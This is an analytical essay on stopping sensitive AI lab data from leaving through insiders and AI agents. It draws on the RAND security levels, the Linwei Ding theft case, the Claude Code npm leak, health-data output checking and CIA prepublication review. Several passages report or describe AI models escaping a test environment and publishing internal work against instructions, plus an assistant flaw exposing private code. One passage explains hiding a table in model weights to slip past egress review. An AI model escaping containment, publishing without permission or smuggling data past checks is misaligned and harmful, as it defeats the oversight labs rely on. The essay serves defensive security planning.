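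Labs have begun to isolate parts of their systems. SiliconANGLE reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had air-gapped portions of its infrastructure. Many other environments described as isolated rely on software for containment, which gives weaker protection. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test in July 2026, they reached customers' systems at other AI infrastructure services as well as Hugging Face, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). The test environment evidently had some path to the outside. After incidents in its own tests, Anthropic also added monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors models during riskier training. The company adjusted the classifier so that training would not reward a model for evading it.

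In its May 2025 account, Anthropic called the bandwidth controls a step towards air-gapped networks, which it thought it might eventually need. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records a plan to simulate its main work on isolated networks at a very small scale, with "green lines" for limited remote connections. In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase's deadline from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on more general security improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

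By 19 October, Anthropic was more optimistic. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but it gives no figure. The company had put less effort into the physical security that such a network would also need. It planned to run inference (using models to answer requests) in isolated environments "in the near future". The public version leaves out some details, partly to avoid informing attackers, and does not mention the bandwidth limits.

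An isolated network would have kept the binding model's table from reaching the researcher's private storage account. It would also hinder the release her reviewers approved, because someone would have to copy the weights to an encrypted drive and carry it to a connected machine.

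## How far can technical controls stop people and AI agents with authorised access?

On an isolated network, somebody still has to carry approved files out on an encrypted drive, and that person could take unapproved files too. Every egress control leaves a few people able to do this, because a lab can't do research if nobody can open its files or send anything out.

### Three insiders with the same access

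Authorised insiders release things they shouldn't for different reasons. A *careless* insider does it unintentionally, by attaching the wrong file or explaining a training trick to a friendly stranger at a conference dinner. A *convinced* insider knowingly breaks the rule because they believe publication is right. The researcher with the binding model was a convinced insider in the version of the story where she posted her table from home. A *thief* takes the artefact for money, a new employer or a foreign government, and hides the theft.

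A warning on the screen may be enough to stop careless insiders, since they want the same thing as the lab. It won't stop insiders who are convinced the research should be public. The risk of being identified may not stop them either, because some people who publish on principle do so under their own names. Thieves do fear being identified, but they may have months to learn which actions the lab records.

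All of them need their access for legitimate work. To train the binding model, the researcher has to open the table, run code on it, download software and discuss results with colleagues elsewhere. The table or the trick could leave the lab by any of these routes. Closing the routes would stop the research too, but if they stay open, a block has to distinguish a harmful transfer from a harmless one with the same sender, the same destination and about the same size. Whether sending a table to a vaccine institute is a leak or a collaboration depends on what the two institutions have agreed, which software can't work out from the file.

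### A thief: Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer hired by Google in 2019, took thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In 2023 he founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said that documents indicated plans to copy Google's computing platform and upgrade it for China's needs. On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

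The judge, Vince Chhabria, set aside the seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government at the relevant time, according to Business Today (2026). He left the seven theft convictions in place. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine, which was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and $25,000 according to Business Today.

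A limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed Ding. If he took 5,000 pages, at a generous 100 kilobytes each, the total would be half a gigabyte. He could have sent that out within a day even under the strict limit of 1 gigabyte a day from the earlier example. He was also an employee, so much of what he did in Google's systems presumably looked like work.

Criminal law can punish people whom technical controls fail to stop, but it acts slowly. Ding was sentenced about three years after he founded his company, and the sentence could not erase what anyone had learned from the documents. It mainly serves to deter other thieves, and a prison term of just under a year may not deter someone who expects to found a valuable company. The case is also no guide to how often insiders steal from AI labs, because the public learns only about those who get caught.

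### A careless release: Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou discovered that Anthropic had published the source code of Claude Code, its AI coding assistant. Anthropic distributes the program through npm, a public registry where developers share software. Version 2.1.88 included a *source map*, a file that links a finished program to the code its developers wrote. Anyone could use it to access nearly 2,000 files containing more than 512,000 lines of code, according to The Hacker News (2026).

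InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that people copied all of the exposed source code to several public repositories within hours. The faulty version is no longer available for download, but withdrawing it did not remove the copies. Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved, and promised measures to prevent it from happening again.

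Paz, an outside expert, told Fortune (2026) that large companies usually put code through several checks before releasing it, and that someone at Anthropic seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed them. If so, that is arguably worse, because the safeguards must have let the file through while working as intended. Another accident the week before had given Fortune a draft blog post about an unannounced tier of models, larger and more capable than Opus.

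The egress controls from the previous section would probably not have blocked this upload. A company that distributes software through npm has to permit uploads to npm. Assuming 40 characters a line, the code comes to about 20 megabytes, which is not unusual for a software package. Someone at Anthropic was also supposed to publish version 2.1.88 that day, but without that file. A more useful check would compare the list of files in each new package with the list in the previous one and stop the release if an unexpected file appeared. Nobody would have to judge what the file means, and a careless employee would have no reason to evade the check.

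### RAND's levels for ideas and for weights

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published RAND's study of how to protect *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. The four-sentence note on how to train the binding model would count as an algorithmic insight. The study is based largely on the judgement of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed in writing. RAND also reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts individually.

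The experts assessed which attacks were feasible for five classes of attacker. The weakest is an amateur with a few days and $1,000, and the strongest is a state that can put 1,000 specialists and $1 billion into one operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then compared these assessments with how well the experts expected the defences to work, and used the gaps to adjust five security levels, one for each class of attacker.

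They list 44 *attack vectors*, or ways of obtaining an insight without permission. RAND's earlier work on model weights had already covered 38 of them. Of the six new ones, five depend on people who talk, listen or look:

- former employees who take knowledge with them
- *elicitation*, in which someone draws information out of an employee through seemingly innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
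- hidden recording devices inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder

The remaining one is tampering with training data so that the finished model later leaks what it has access to.

Workshop participants consistently ranked threats involving people highest. Technical controls alone cannot prevent employees from revealing sensitive information in conference presentations or at social gatherings. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that researchers may not know which details their employer wants to protect. Participants also thought that even an amateur could exploit some weaknesses, including former employees, exposed passwords and misconfigured systems.

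These are opinions, and nobody measured how often such leaks happen. Only one participant is listed under AI research and one under AI safety, while three specialised in attacks that work through people. This mix may have influenced the ranking.

RAND (2024) developed the original five levels for weights after interviewing 32 experts. The table compares what the two studies add at each level relevant to insiders.

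| Level | Attackers it should stop | Added for weights (2024) | Added for ideas and methods (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic hackers | Weights stay on servers, and insiders are not considered | Sharing within the teams that need to know, training, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Approval by several people, fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying hard | Data-loss prevention, formal compartments, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
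| 4 | Most operations by capable states | Hardware limits on output rate | Review of publications, two-person access, searches on leaving secure rooms |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | No remote work, and nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments |

In 2024 RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a lab at level 2, even though that level isn't meant to stop them. RAND also judged level 5 impossible to reach at the time.

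For protecting ideas, RAND places data-loss prevention one level before any review of papers, blog posts and social media. A lab could therefore meet all of level 3, which is supposed to stop insiders, without anyone reading a conference talk in advance. This seems odd given that the experts worried most about what people say at conferences, though level 2 does include staff training. It is probably because RAND arranged the levels by the strength of a deliberate attacker. Someone who intends to steal an idea will not submit it for review, and mandatory review of everything staff publish heavily burdens a research group.

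A lab that fears it may publish something dangerous has a different problem and shouldn't wait for level 4, because the researcher's mutation table is dangerous whether or not a foreign intelligence service is looking for it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that their levels are not a standard or a checklist, and that they leave each organisation to decide what to protect.

### Which insiders Anthropic's policy covers

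RAND's level 3 covers even a senior member of the research team who turns against the company. Anthropic's level 3, the security standard it applied to Claude Opus 4, was narrower. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists employees among the people the standard has to stop, but a footnote limits this to "basic" insider risk. The footnote classes people with access to the weights as a "sophisticated" risk, which the standard does not cover. The standard also excludes insiders whom a state has compromised.

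"Sophisticated" refers to access, not skill. An engineer who looks after the servers would be a sophisticated risk even without any hacking ability, while a talented hacker in the sales department would be a basic one. The standard therefore covered the employees with the least opportunity to take the weights but not those with the most.

This version took effect on 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic released Opus 4. Anthropic called the change a minor revision. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so an ordinary disgruntled engineer with access to the weights was arguably in scope.

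The policy's reason for excluding states that specifically target the company is that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reason doesn't apply to an insider, who could give the weights to anyone or publish them. A better defence is that Anthropic openly said what it did not yet claim to prevent, since a narrow, true claim is more useful to customers and regulators than a broad, false one.

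Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that security must now protect against insider threats. He adds that Anthropic recommends the whole industry protect itself against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and that it refers to RAND's level 4. Recommending this to the industry is weaker than Anthropic promising it for its own servers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, covers industry-wide recommendations in one chapter and the company's own Frontier Safety Roadmap and risk reports in others.

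Because the recommendation includes the chief executive, a lab that follows it needs systems in which no single person can remove the weights, whatever their rank. Most security rules let someone senior grant exceptions, and an attacker who controls that person or their account can grant them too.

### A second person's approval

*Two-party authorisation* requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. Software can enforce this rule. For example, a lab can split the key to an encrypted file so that the file opens only when two people each supply their part. In the earlier example of the five labs, one overconfident lab was enough to release a harmful table. Two-party authorisation addresses that problem because one person's conviction is no longer enough.

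How well a second person's approval prevents careless mistakes depends on whether that person inspects the release. As an invented example, suppose an employee attaches a wrong file to ten releases in 10,000, and a colleague who inspects a release properly notices nine mistakes out of ten. If the colleague inspects every release, one in 10,000 goes out with a wrong file. If the colleague inspects one release in five and approves the rest on trust, about eight in 10,000 do. Many programmers will have worked with someone who approves releases on trust. Requiring a second person to approve "publish version 2.1.88" would have done little to protect Claude Code unless the approver had seen the list of files.

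When someone is acting deliberately, it matters who chooses the approver. Suppose 50 colleagues can approve a request, and each has an independent 2% chance of approving a bad one out of sympathy, haste or greed. The chance that at least one would approve it is 64% (1 − 0.98^50), and an insider who has worked with them for years may well know which one. If the system assigns an approver at random and allows no second attempt, the chance of approval falls to 2%.

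These figures hold only if colleagues decide independently, and often they don't. If the whole virology team thinks the reviewers were wrong about the binding model's table, any of them might approve its release. The approver should therefore sometimes come from another team, although an outsider is less likely to understand what the table contains.

### Fewer people and smaller compartments

A lab can also reduce the number of people who could leak an artefact. If each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63% with 1,000 people and 3% with 30. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed strongly about restricting access this far. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

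For weights, a lab can partly avoid the dispute by letting people use a model without giving them the file. RAND points out that most people who work with a model don't need to read all of its weights. They can send it requests, or run approved experiments on it, through an interface that returns results but makes the weights hard to copy. A thousand employees could then use a model while only 30 have direct access to its weights.

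This doesn't work for ideas. A researcher has to learn a training trick to use it, and she can then explain it to anyone. Datasets are somewhere in between. The lab could have kept the mutation table on a protected machine and had the researcher send her training code there. She would have received the finished model but never the data, so she would have had no copy at home to post. But people who train models are constantly checking their raw data for errors, and she would have found it harder to notice, say, a batch of measurements in the wrong units.

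*Compartments* divide secret work into parts and give each person access only to some of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this the central principle for protecting insights. At level 2, staff informally share sensitive results only with the teams that need them. At level 3, each compartment has a code name, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. At level 4, each has its own encryption keys, so a spy who gets a job in one compartment can't read the files of another.

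Compartments limit how much any one insider can give away, whatever the motive, but research suffers when people can't combine ideas. Someone may spend months on a problem that another compartment has already solved. Compartments also hinder review, because the people assessing the binding model need to know about the weights, the table and the trick together, and the danger comes from combining them. Thorough review therefore creates a small group of insiders who know more than most researchers, and the lab has to trust them too.

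### Records of who did what

*Logging* means recording who opened, copied or sent a file, and when. It doesn't stop anything by itself. Its first benefit is that it can help an organisation notice a careless employee's mistake before outsiders do, which reduces the damage. An outsider was the first to notice the mistake with Claude Code.

Logs also help a lab identify who leaked something. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would give each person or team a slightly different copy of a sensitive document, so that the lab can trace a leaked copy to its source. They would also require people in powerful positions to take holidays and rotate duties, because whoever fills in may notice irregularities.

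Being identifiable deters a thief who has a career to lose, if the penalty is serious and the thief expects the lab to read its logs. It deters an insider who acts from conviction much less. Giving such insiders a credible way to object may achieve more than logging more of what they do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected channels for reporting concerns as early as level 2, but these are for staff who think the company is being reckless. The researcher with the binding model thought the company was being too cautious, so she needed a way to appeal against the reviewers' decision.

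All this monitoring burdens employees. At the higher levels, the lab would track their travel, ask about their relationships and search them at the door. The experts in the 2026 study broadly agreed about how burdensome the strictest measures are, but disagreed about whether the benefits justify them. Heavy surveillance might also drive away employees who have other job offers, and they would take valuable knowledge with them.

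### AI agents that can publish

Labs give AI agents access to internal files because the agents would be of little use without it. An agent that writes software needs to read existing code, install packages and often upload its work. If it can upload to a public website, it can publish internal files there.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the general public, posted internal work publicly. An OpenAI model posted to GitHub, a website where developers share code, against its instructions. Both companies' launch procedures cover decisions about whether to release a model, so they don't apply when a model publishes something itself.

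It is hard to say which kind of human insider these agents resemble. A model that posts to the wrong place may have misunderstood its task, like a careless employee, or it may have put finishing the task above the instruction, which is closer to the convinced insider. Labs most fear a model that secretly pursues its own aim. The post looks the same in each case, so a lab needs controls that work whatever the cause.

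OpenAI's new safety reviews before each stage of deployment and Anthropic's monitoring of models during riskier training could make a repeat less likely. But a reviewer who approves a model for internal use is predicting how it will behave over thousands of later tasks, not checking the files it might post.

In some ways, technical controls can restrict agents more tightly than people. An agent has no home computer and doesn't meet outsiders in person. A lab can run it without any outside connection, open one for a single approved upload, and record everything it does. People couldn't reasonably work under these conditions, but an agent would only work more slowly.

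Many of RAND's safeguards against insiders assume the insider is a person. Confidentiality agreements and the threat of prison do little to restrain an AI model. Requiring a second agent to approve the first one's uploads is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, particularly if both run on the same model, because they are then likely to misread an instruction in the same way.

The coding assistants that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn about can also use their access rights to carry material from one compartment into another. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract code and passwords from other people's private repositories. A lab can limit the damage by giving an agent only the access of the person it is working for. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban coding assistants that send data to an outside company.

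Having people approve everything that agents send out is impractical at scale. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 agents and each makes 20 outside connections a day. At two minutes per approval, the 20,000 requests would keep 83 people busy for eight hours a day, and they would soon be approving without looking. If only 1% of the requests would make something public, software could handle the rest, and about four people could spend ten minutes on each of the remaining 200.

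The four approvers would need to see exactly what the agent wants to publish and where. An agent asked to share the binding model's results with a partner institute might prepare an upload to a public repository because researchers usually share results that way. Anyone who reads the destination can catch that mistake in seconds, but recognising that the attached table of numbers is dangerous requires a virologist and probably takes more than ten minutes.

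## What happens where human checks and technical blocks are used together?

British facilities that hold confidential health and tax records routinely have someone inspect each file before it leaves their closed systems, and US intelligence agencies have reviewed their employees' writing since the 1970s. Like them, an AI lab would have to decide who does the checking, what the reviewers look for and how long people wait for a decision.

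### One request at a secure data facility

A *trusted research environment* is a closed computer system in which approved researchers analyse confidential records. They can work fairly freely inside it, but they can't export any file until staff have checked it, according to *GRAIMATTER*, from DARE UK, a British programme that funds work on such facilities. Staff look for results that reveal something about an identifiable person. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, give the example of a table showing that a single female accountant from Cornwall has died of a new Covid variant. Her neighbours could identify her even though the table doesn't name her.

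Suppose a researcher wants to publish a table of how many patients in each district have a rare disease. On OpenSAFELY, a platform for health research, her request would go through the steps described in the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025):

1. She writes code, the platform runs it on records she never sees, and she looks at the resulting table inside the secure environment.
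2. She checks the table for anything that could identify a patient. Every user has to complete training in this first.
3. She fills in a form explaining what each file shows and what she has done to protect patients.
4. Two checkers, who have passed an exam and can't see the raw records either, mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected.
5. If they want a change, they explain it, and she makes it and submits the file again.
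6. Once both checkers approve, the table leaves the secure environment.

Some facilities add automated tests. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, describes software that a British project, also called SACRO, built for this. Instead of her usual command for making a table, the researcher uses SACRO's version, which makes the same table and tests it against the facility's limits. If the facility wants at least ten patients in every cell and one district has three, the software flags that cell. It can also blank the cell and recalculate the totals so that nobody can find the missing number by subtraction. The researcher can accept this or ask for an exception.

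The human checkers then see the table with the flagged cells highlighted. They can overrule the software's recommendation but must add a comment, according to DARE UK's *SACRO* (2024). They may release everything, part of it or nothing. If they hold anything back, they send the researcher a report explaining why. HDR UK's *SAFE Outputs*, a set of principles for these facilities, also requires an appeals process.

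Some results need only a brief administrative check before release. Ritchie and colleagues explain that the numbers in an ordinary regression, which describe how strongly things like age and income are related, depend on everyone in the data and practically never reveal one person. Checkers call these "safe statistics". They have to inspect every frequency table, however, because any cell might contain only one person.

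### How long the checks take

Between July 2021 and October 2022, OpenSAFELY received 447 requests, and the monthly number rose from fewer than 10 to more than 40. The median request contained five files. Checkers answered 49% of requests within two days and 91% within a week, according to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023). Of the 75 requests that checkers timed, about 95% took less than half an hour, but those that took 30 to 40 minutes took up just over 30% of the total time.

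Even if each check took half an hour, 40 requests a month would take each of two checkers only 20 hours. DARE UK's *SOAR* reports that the Secure Research Service of the UK's Office for National Statistics, which has a much larger workload, supports more than 800 projects and has two checkers independently review every output. The Bennett Institute gives the service's turnaround time as five days. Smith and colleagues found that checks can take over ten days at some busier facilities, and they typically take longer for AI models.

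These figures measure speed, and there is much less evidence on accuracy. The UK TRE Community's *Streamlining manual output checking* (2023) says manual checks can be prone to errors but gives no error rate. A facility with two checkers could estimate one from its own records. Suppose each checker finds 20 problems in the same batch of files, and 16 are the same. Each has then found 80% of what the other found, which suggests there were 25 problems in all. Together they found 24, so about one got past both. If only 10 problems were the same, the estimate would be 40 problems, with ten missed. The true number could be higher, because this method assumes the checkers work independently and every problem is equally easy to spot.

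Checkers can also do everything right and still release something that identifies a patient. Suppose one table shows that 40 people in a town have diabetes, and another, released a year later, shows that 39 people under 90 have it. Each number is well above the minimum of ten, but together they show that one person aged 90 or over has diabetes. Smith and colleagues know of no satisfactory solution to this problem, called *differencing*. The protein model and the mutation table that two institutions publish separately pose a very similar problem.

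### Why a trained model is harder to check than a table

Researchers increasingly want to train AI models on confidential records and take the models out of the facilities that hold those records. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) points out that many facilities let researchers train a model but not export it, so nobody outside can reproduce the results. The facilities had reason to be cautious, because they had no mature processes for controlling what a model might reveal, according to *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, 2022).

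The first difficulty is that people can't check a trained AI model by reading it. Ritchie and colleagues note that a very large statistical model may contain a hundred or more numbers, while a trained AI model can contain millions, usually in a file format that people can't read. Some types of model also store part of their training data. A support vector machine, for example, classifies new cases by comparing them with certain examples it has kept, so exporting one trained on patient data also exports some patients' records. Researchers may not realise this, and checkers can't always tell the records from the rest of the file.

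A model can leak information even if it contains no complete records. In a *membership attack*, someone uses the model to test whether a particular person was in the training data. If all the patients in the data had the same disease, this would reveal that person's diagnosis. In *model inversion*, the attacker tries to reconstruct the training data from the model's numbers.

A dishonest researcher could also hide data in a model. Ritchie and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone has done this with ordinary statistical results, where it takes a lot of effort for little reward. But a medical image or a genome might be worth hiding, and a model has plenty of room. The mutation table behind the binding model takes up 4 megabytes, or 32 million binary digits. By changing only the last binary digit of each weight she used, the researcher could fit the whole table into about one in every 300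 of the model's ten billion weights, probably without any noticeable effect on the model. Even an egress rule that allows only the exact file her reviewers approved would let the hidden table through.

The GRAIMATTER project, which produced the green paper, drew up draft recommendations for releasing models. It concluded that a model can leak in so many ways that even a well-trained and well-meaning researcher may miss some, so it recommended a second check by a machine learning expert trained to spot these risks. Ritchie and colleagues, who include several members of the project, suggest further options. A facility could let only its most trusted researchers train models, audit the whole process from the data to the finished model, or require a training method that limits how much any one record can influence the result. They also note that researchers rarely need to export a model, so a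 facility might well be able to spend days checking one, even though it could never do that for every table.

### What SACRO's trials found

SACRO took up this work and tried its software in several facilities. The Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland ran it on code and files from past projects, compared the results with those of human checkers, and found the software just as accurate. This is encouraging, but the case study gives no figures, and a comparison with human decisions can't reveal mistakes that people and software both make. Grampian also had to install the software in a separate part of its system and asked for a version that covered more types of analysis.

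SACRO's tools simulate attacks on trained models and summarise the results in a risk report. Facilities used them on real requests to export models. Smith and colleagues found they could predict with high accuracy when a *tree-based* model, which reaches its answer through a series of simple decisions, was riskier than necessary. The risk was only weakly related to how well the model performed, so researchers may often be able to make a model safer without making it much worse. Smith and colleagues left more complex models for later work.

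Public Health Scotland and the SAIL Databank in Wales are among the organisations deploying SACRO, according to *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022). The Office for National Statistics has also tested semi-automated checking, in one of six pilots covering several kinds of new technology for secure facilities. The pilots' final reports came out in 2026. DARE UK concluded that governance, policy and coordination, as well as the technology itself, were holding back wider use.

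All of these checks protect the people in the data, and none assesses misuse. The researcher's mutation table contains no patients, so an output checker could correctly find no privacy risk and release it. Ritchie and colleagues treat a model's intended use as a risk of the project, separate from the risks of its output. A facility can refuse a project before the research starts, but the staff who check the results at the end are looking for privacy risks.

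### What intelligence officers may publish

A closed system can't stop its users from sharing what they remember. A retired CIA officer no longer has the files but still knows what was in them, and may want to write a book. US intelligence agencies therefore have *prepublication review*, in which people who had lawful access to secrets must submit their writing for approval. It covers the kind of material that egress blocking can't, such as the researcher's four-sentence note.

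The CIA's *Keeping Secrets Safe* explains that officers sign a secrecy agreement as a condition of employment, and that it binds them for life. The agreement requires them to submit anything related to intelligence that they intend to make public, including speeches, novels and blog posts, for review before they show it to an editor, a co-author or a family member. They can write about unrelated subjects, such as gardening or wine, without review.

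The courts have supported the agency. In the 1970s a federal appeals court allowed it to enforce such an agreement against a former employee, Victor Marchetti. In 1980, in *Snepp v. United States*, the Supreme Court let the government take a former officer's earnings from a book because he had published it without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in that case that the book contained classified information.

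The review board has its own research staff and members from each of the CIA's main divisions, according to Intelligence Community News' *How the CIA's Publications Review Board safeguards the nation*. The staff work out which parts of the agency a manuscript concerns, consult other agencies if necessary and research what is classified. The lead reviewer then tells the author what to remove. Information may be classified if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause identifiable damage to national security. The CIA's reviewers therefore answer a narrower question than an AI lab's reviewers, who must also consider how much good a publication would do.

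### Delays and disputed cuts

The CIA received 43 submissions for prepublication review in 1977 and more than 8,400 in 2015, according to the complaint in *Edgar et al v. Coats et al* (Justia, 2019), a lawsuit that five former public servants brought against the review system. The chairman of the CIA's review board testified in 1983 that the average review took 13 days, but a draft report by the agency's inspector general, quoted in the complaint, projected that a new book-length manuscript would take over a year. The report also said the board was struggling with timeliness and "to some extent thoroughness/quality".

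The plaintiffs also complained about the decisions, according to *Edgar v. Haines* by the ACLU, a civil liberties group that helped bring the case. Mark Fallon, a former naval investigator, wrote a book criticising the Bush administration's torture policies, and the government returned it with 113 redactions, many of them covering information that was already public. Richard Immerman, a historian who had worked for the Director of National Intelligence, waited nearly six months for a response to his book on the CIA. The agency then demanded extensive cuts, all to material from public sources, some of which it had published itself. The plaintiffs also said that agencies reviewed favoured officials' manuscripts faster and more sympathetically.

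This is one side's account, though the inspector general's draft supports the part about delay. Some cuts of already public information may also be reasonable. A rumour about a secret operation becomes more useful to a foreign government if a former officer repeats it, because readers may take that as confirmation. The CIA warns its authors that they may unwittingly share information that people think is public but the government has never officially released.

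A district judge dismissed the lawsuit in April 2020, an appeals court ruled in June 2021 that the system did not violate the right to free speech, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*. The courts allowed agencies to run such a system but did not decide whether the agencies had good reasons for cutting any particular sentence.

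The CIA's review of a novel by a former undercover officer shows how much a decision can change. According to enikos.gr's *Αποκαλύψεις από πρώην στέλεχος της CIA*, which relays a *Washington Post* report, the agency rejected *The Pickle Factory* in 2014. The author, who uses the name Sam R. Oyken, says the CIA told him for years that he could not publish a single word. A senior official reversed the ban in 2017. Oyken says the agency then tried to delete more than half of the book, and he fought the cuts sentence by sentence until it gave final approval in early 2026. The CIA declined to comment. Some of the secrets may have become less sensitive over the years, but the report also mentions changes in the agency's leadership, which should not affect whether a sentence is dangerous.

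### How much of this an AI lab could copy

Output checking is manageable partly because few results have to leave. The median OpenSAFELY project had made only two requests. AI researchers, by contrast, exchange code, data and messages with the outside world all day, and the 1,000-person lab in the data-loss example made a million outgoing transfers a year. If two people each spent ten minutes on every transfer, the lab would need about 200 full-time checkers. Checking only the 2,000 transfers from restricted folders would take about 670 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job.

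A lab could therefore use a closed system with output checking for its most dangerous data, such as the mutation table. However, the people in the lab may behave differently from the users of a health database, most of whom want to publish statistics and have nothing to gain from smuggling out a patient's record. A lab also has to consider thieves and convinced insiders.

Prepublication review could help with papers and talks, where closed systems are weakest, but a lab can't threaten the same penalties as the government. Criminal laws on classified information don't cover most of what an AI company wants to keep secret. A lab could sue for breach of contract, and it might try to claim an author's earnings, as the government did in *Snepp*. Losing earnings wouldn't deter a researcher who posts her table online for free. Prosecutors can use trade-secret law, but Linwei Ding received less than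 a year in prison under it.

A lifelong duty would also give a company a say over what its former employees write about it. An author who disagrees with the CIA can argue in court that the government is violating the constitutional right to free speech, but that right generally doesn't bind a private employer. Google's reviewers asked for a more positive tone in a paper about the kind of product Google makes, so a lab that copies the CIA's system should probably limit it to a short, published list of dangerous subjects.

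The biggest difference is in how reviewers recognise harm. An output checker can count the patients in a cell, and a CIA reviewer can look up whether a fact is classified. An AI lab's reviewers have to predict what strangers might do with something new, and the H5N1 board split 12 to 6 on that kind of question. A fixed classification such as the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would make their job more like an output checker's, at least for viral data. If a table fell into the highest level, a checker could stop it without predicting anything. Virologists would still have to judge the risks, but only once, when they define the levels, and any mistakes they made would carry over into the checkers' decisions.
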